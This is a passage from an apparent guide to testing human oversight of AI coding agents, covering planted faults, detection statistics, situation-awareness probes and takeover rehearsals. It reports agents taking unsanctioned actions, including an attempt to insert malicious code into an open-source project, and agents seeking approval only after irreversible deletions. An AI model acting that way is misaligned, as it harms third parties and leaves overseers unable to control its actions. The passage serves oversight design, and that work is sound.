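Suppose the company plants 30 faults and the engineer catches four. That is 13 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 31 percent. If the true detection rate were 31 percent, the engineer would catch four or fewer only about one time in 40, and if it were 4 percent, catching four or more would be about as unlikely. The test cannot show whether the true rate is 5 percent or 25 percent. It does show that the rate is far below 90 percent, so 30 faults are plenty to discover that oversight has failed.

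Showing that an engineer rarely misses faults takes a lot of evidence. An engineer who misses one fault in ten has about a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 faults is barely compatible with a miss rate of about 10 percent. As a rule of thumb, after *n* catches and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 percent, the engineer would have to catch 300 in a row.

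Now suppose the company wants to accept an engineer who catches 90 percent of faults but not one who catches 80 percent. It sets a pass mark, and the binomial distribution gives each engineer's chance of passing:

| Planted faults | Pass mark | Chance that an 80% engineer passes | Chance that a 90% engineer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 12% | 65% |
| 50 | 45 | 5% | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 5% | 88% |

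With 30 faults, the company would fail the better engineer about a third of the time. A reasonable test needs 80 to 100 faults, which takes about eight weeks at 12 a week. Comparing an engineer who catches 80 percent of faults with one who catches 90 percent takes about 200 faults each. Ten engineers in the same role could produce 100 results in a week, but these would test the role rather than any one engineer.

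These calculations assume the faults are separate tests of similar difficulty. Showing the engineer the same bad command ten times is closer to one test than to ten.

### Testing late as well as early

An overall detection rate can hide a decline within sessions. If the engineer catches 45 of 50 faults in the first half of each session and 30 of 50 in the second, the overall rate is 75 percent, but it falls from 90 percent (95 percent confidence interval 78 to 97) in the first half to 60 percent (45 to 74) in the second. The company could shorten the sessions and keep most of the period when the engineer catches more faults.

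CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which busy airport screeners' detection of planted images began to fall after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. The company should therefore plant equal numbers of faults in each part of the session, at times the engineer cannot guess. It should also plant some during outages and other busy periods.

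### Freezing the work to ask questions

Planted faults show whether the engineer refuses a bad command, but not what the engineer understood. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests understanding directly by freezing the task and asking questions. In one flight simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers froze the flight six times and asked 38 questions in all.

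The method also works at a desk. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise that paused twice a day while staff answered a questionnaire on their computers. The company could do the same once or twice a session, asking staff what each agent is working on, what it last changed and what it will do next.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 earlier reviews, which together include at least 477 studies, and recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Asking questions while the work continued detected an expected difference less often, in 64 percent of studies. According to one of the reviews, self-ratings are unreliable because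 they reflect people's confidence and workload.

Few studies have examined SAGAT's reliability, and freezing real work is often impractical, though pausing a coding agent usually causes little disruption. Writing the questions requires a detailed analysis of the job, which the company already has in its abstraction hierarchy and interdependence table, and the questions are hard to reuse. The company should ask them at random times, because engineers who know when to expect questions will catch up on the agents' work just beforehand.

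### Rehearsing a takeover

A takeover rehearsal covers the last two rows of the table. On the test copy, a colleague makes one agent start damaging records while the engineer is in a meeting. When the engineer returns, he or she has to find the fault, halt the agents, work out what has changed and put it right. The colleague times each step while other agents keep asking for approval.

The test should measure the time from when the damage starts until the records are correct again. If timing stops when the engineer presses the button, the company will learn nothing about repair. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but no response removed the error. Those agents mostly had to correct themselves. An engineer may do better, but can also raise the alarm without repairing the damage.

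A rehearsal may also reveal that an agent asks for approval too late for a refusal to matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that if an agent asks for permission after doing something irreversible, the request is only a notification. For example, if the agent has permanently deleted records, an engineer's refusal won't restore them.

### Objections to planted faults

Engineers may resent a company that tries to trick them. This worry is reasonable, but the two airport studies did not measure resentment. The company can reduce it by announcing the programme in advance, as the European airport did, and by using the results to change the role before blaming the engineer. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but with 30 planted faults, doing the same would often punish engineers for bad luck. Feedback may make the job more satisfying, since an engineer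 who catches a planted fault learns at once that the check was worth doing.

People may also learn to recognise planted images instead of real dangers. Screeners have said that they sometimes spot planted images because they look artificial. To test how much this matters, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners 600 images from an airport. About one image in six contained a threat that was easier to find because it was at an odd angle to the objects around it. Removing these images would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

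A larger distortion came from putting threats in nearly empty bags, where they are easy to see. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded the simplest bags, detection was about 10 percentage points lower. The engineer would make the same mistake by planting obviously dangerous commands in quiet moments. The company should retire planted commands that everybody catches, write new ones regularly and occasionally run a covert test. For example, a colleague could give an agent a subtly wrong instruction on the test copy, so that the bad request comes from the agent itself.

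Planted tests can also falsely reassure reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports no planted threat, a baggage screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, an engineer who has just caught a planted request may approve the real one that follows without checking it properly.

The hardest objection to testing with planted faults is that nobody can plant a fault that nobody has imagined. Covert tests, other companies' incidents and faults written by outsiders widen the range, and freeze-and-ask questions test understanding that may help with unfamiliar faults. But a high score on planted faults is evidence only about faults of that kind. For other faults, the company has to rely on limits that work even when nobody recognises the danger, such as reversible deletion and narrow permissions.

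### A near miss that depended on vigilance

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. A human maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the project, caught the code and refused to approve it.

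AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the test does not show how agents behave in ordinary use. But AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The maintainer's attention was a hidden dependency. The maintainer had no role in the test, and AISI could not have known how often such a person would refuse. The refusal is good evidence that human review can work, but one catch in one attempt is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent.

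AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

### When to reopen the table

Expiry dates deal with slow changes such as fading skill. Some events should reopen the table at once:

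| Event | Why the ratings may be wrong | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | it may make different mistakes and describe them more convincingly | plant faults based on the new model's own errors |
| More agents per person | a fifth agent would fill about 81 percent of the engineer's 20 minutes an hour | repeat the workload and time-window tests |
| Staff turnover | the ratings describe somebody who has left | blank the newcomer's cells and test them |
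| A changed permission or database rule | an agent may no longer wait, or a deletion may remove more | try the action on the test copy |
| A near miss | the safeguard that worked may not be in the table | add it, with a blank rating |
| A long run without faults | people stop expecting faults, and real ones give no evidence about detection | plant faults, especially late in sessions |

Managers will probably find the last event the hardest to accept, because a quiet year looks like a reason to give the engineer less time for checking. But at the rates used earlier, the automated check lets through only about 0.4 dangerous actions a week, so in about one four-week period in five, none would reach the engineer. Such a period would be quiet even if the engineer would approve every dangerous action. The company could test whether the engineer catches dangerous actions by planting 30 faults over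 two and a half weeks.
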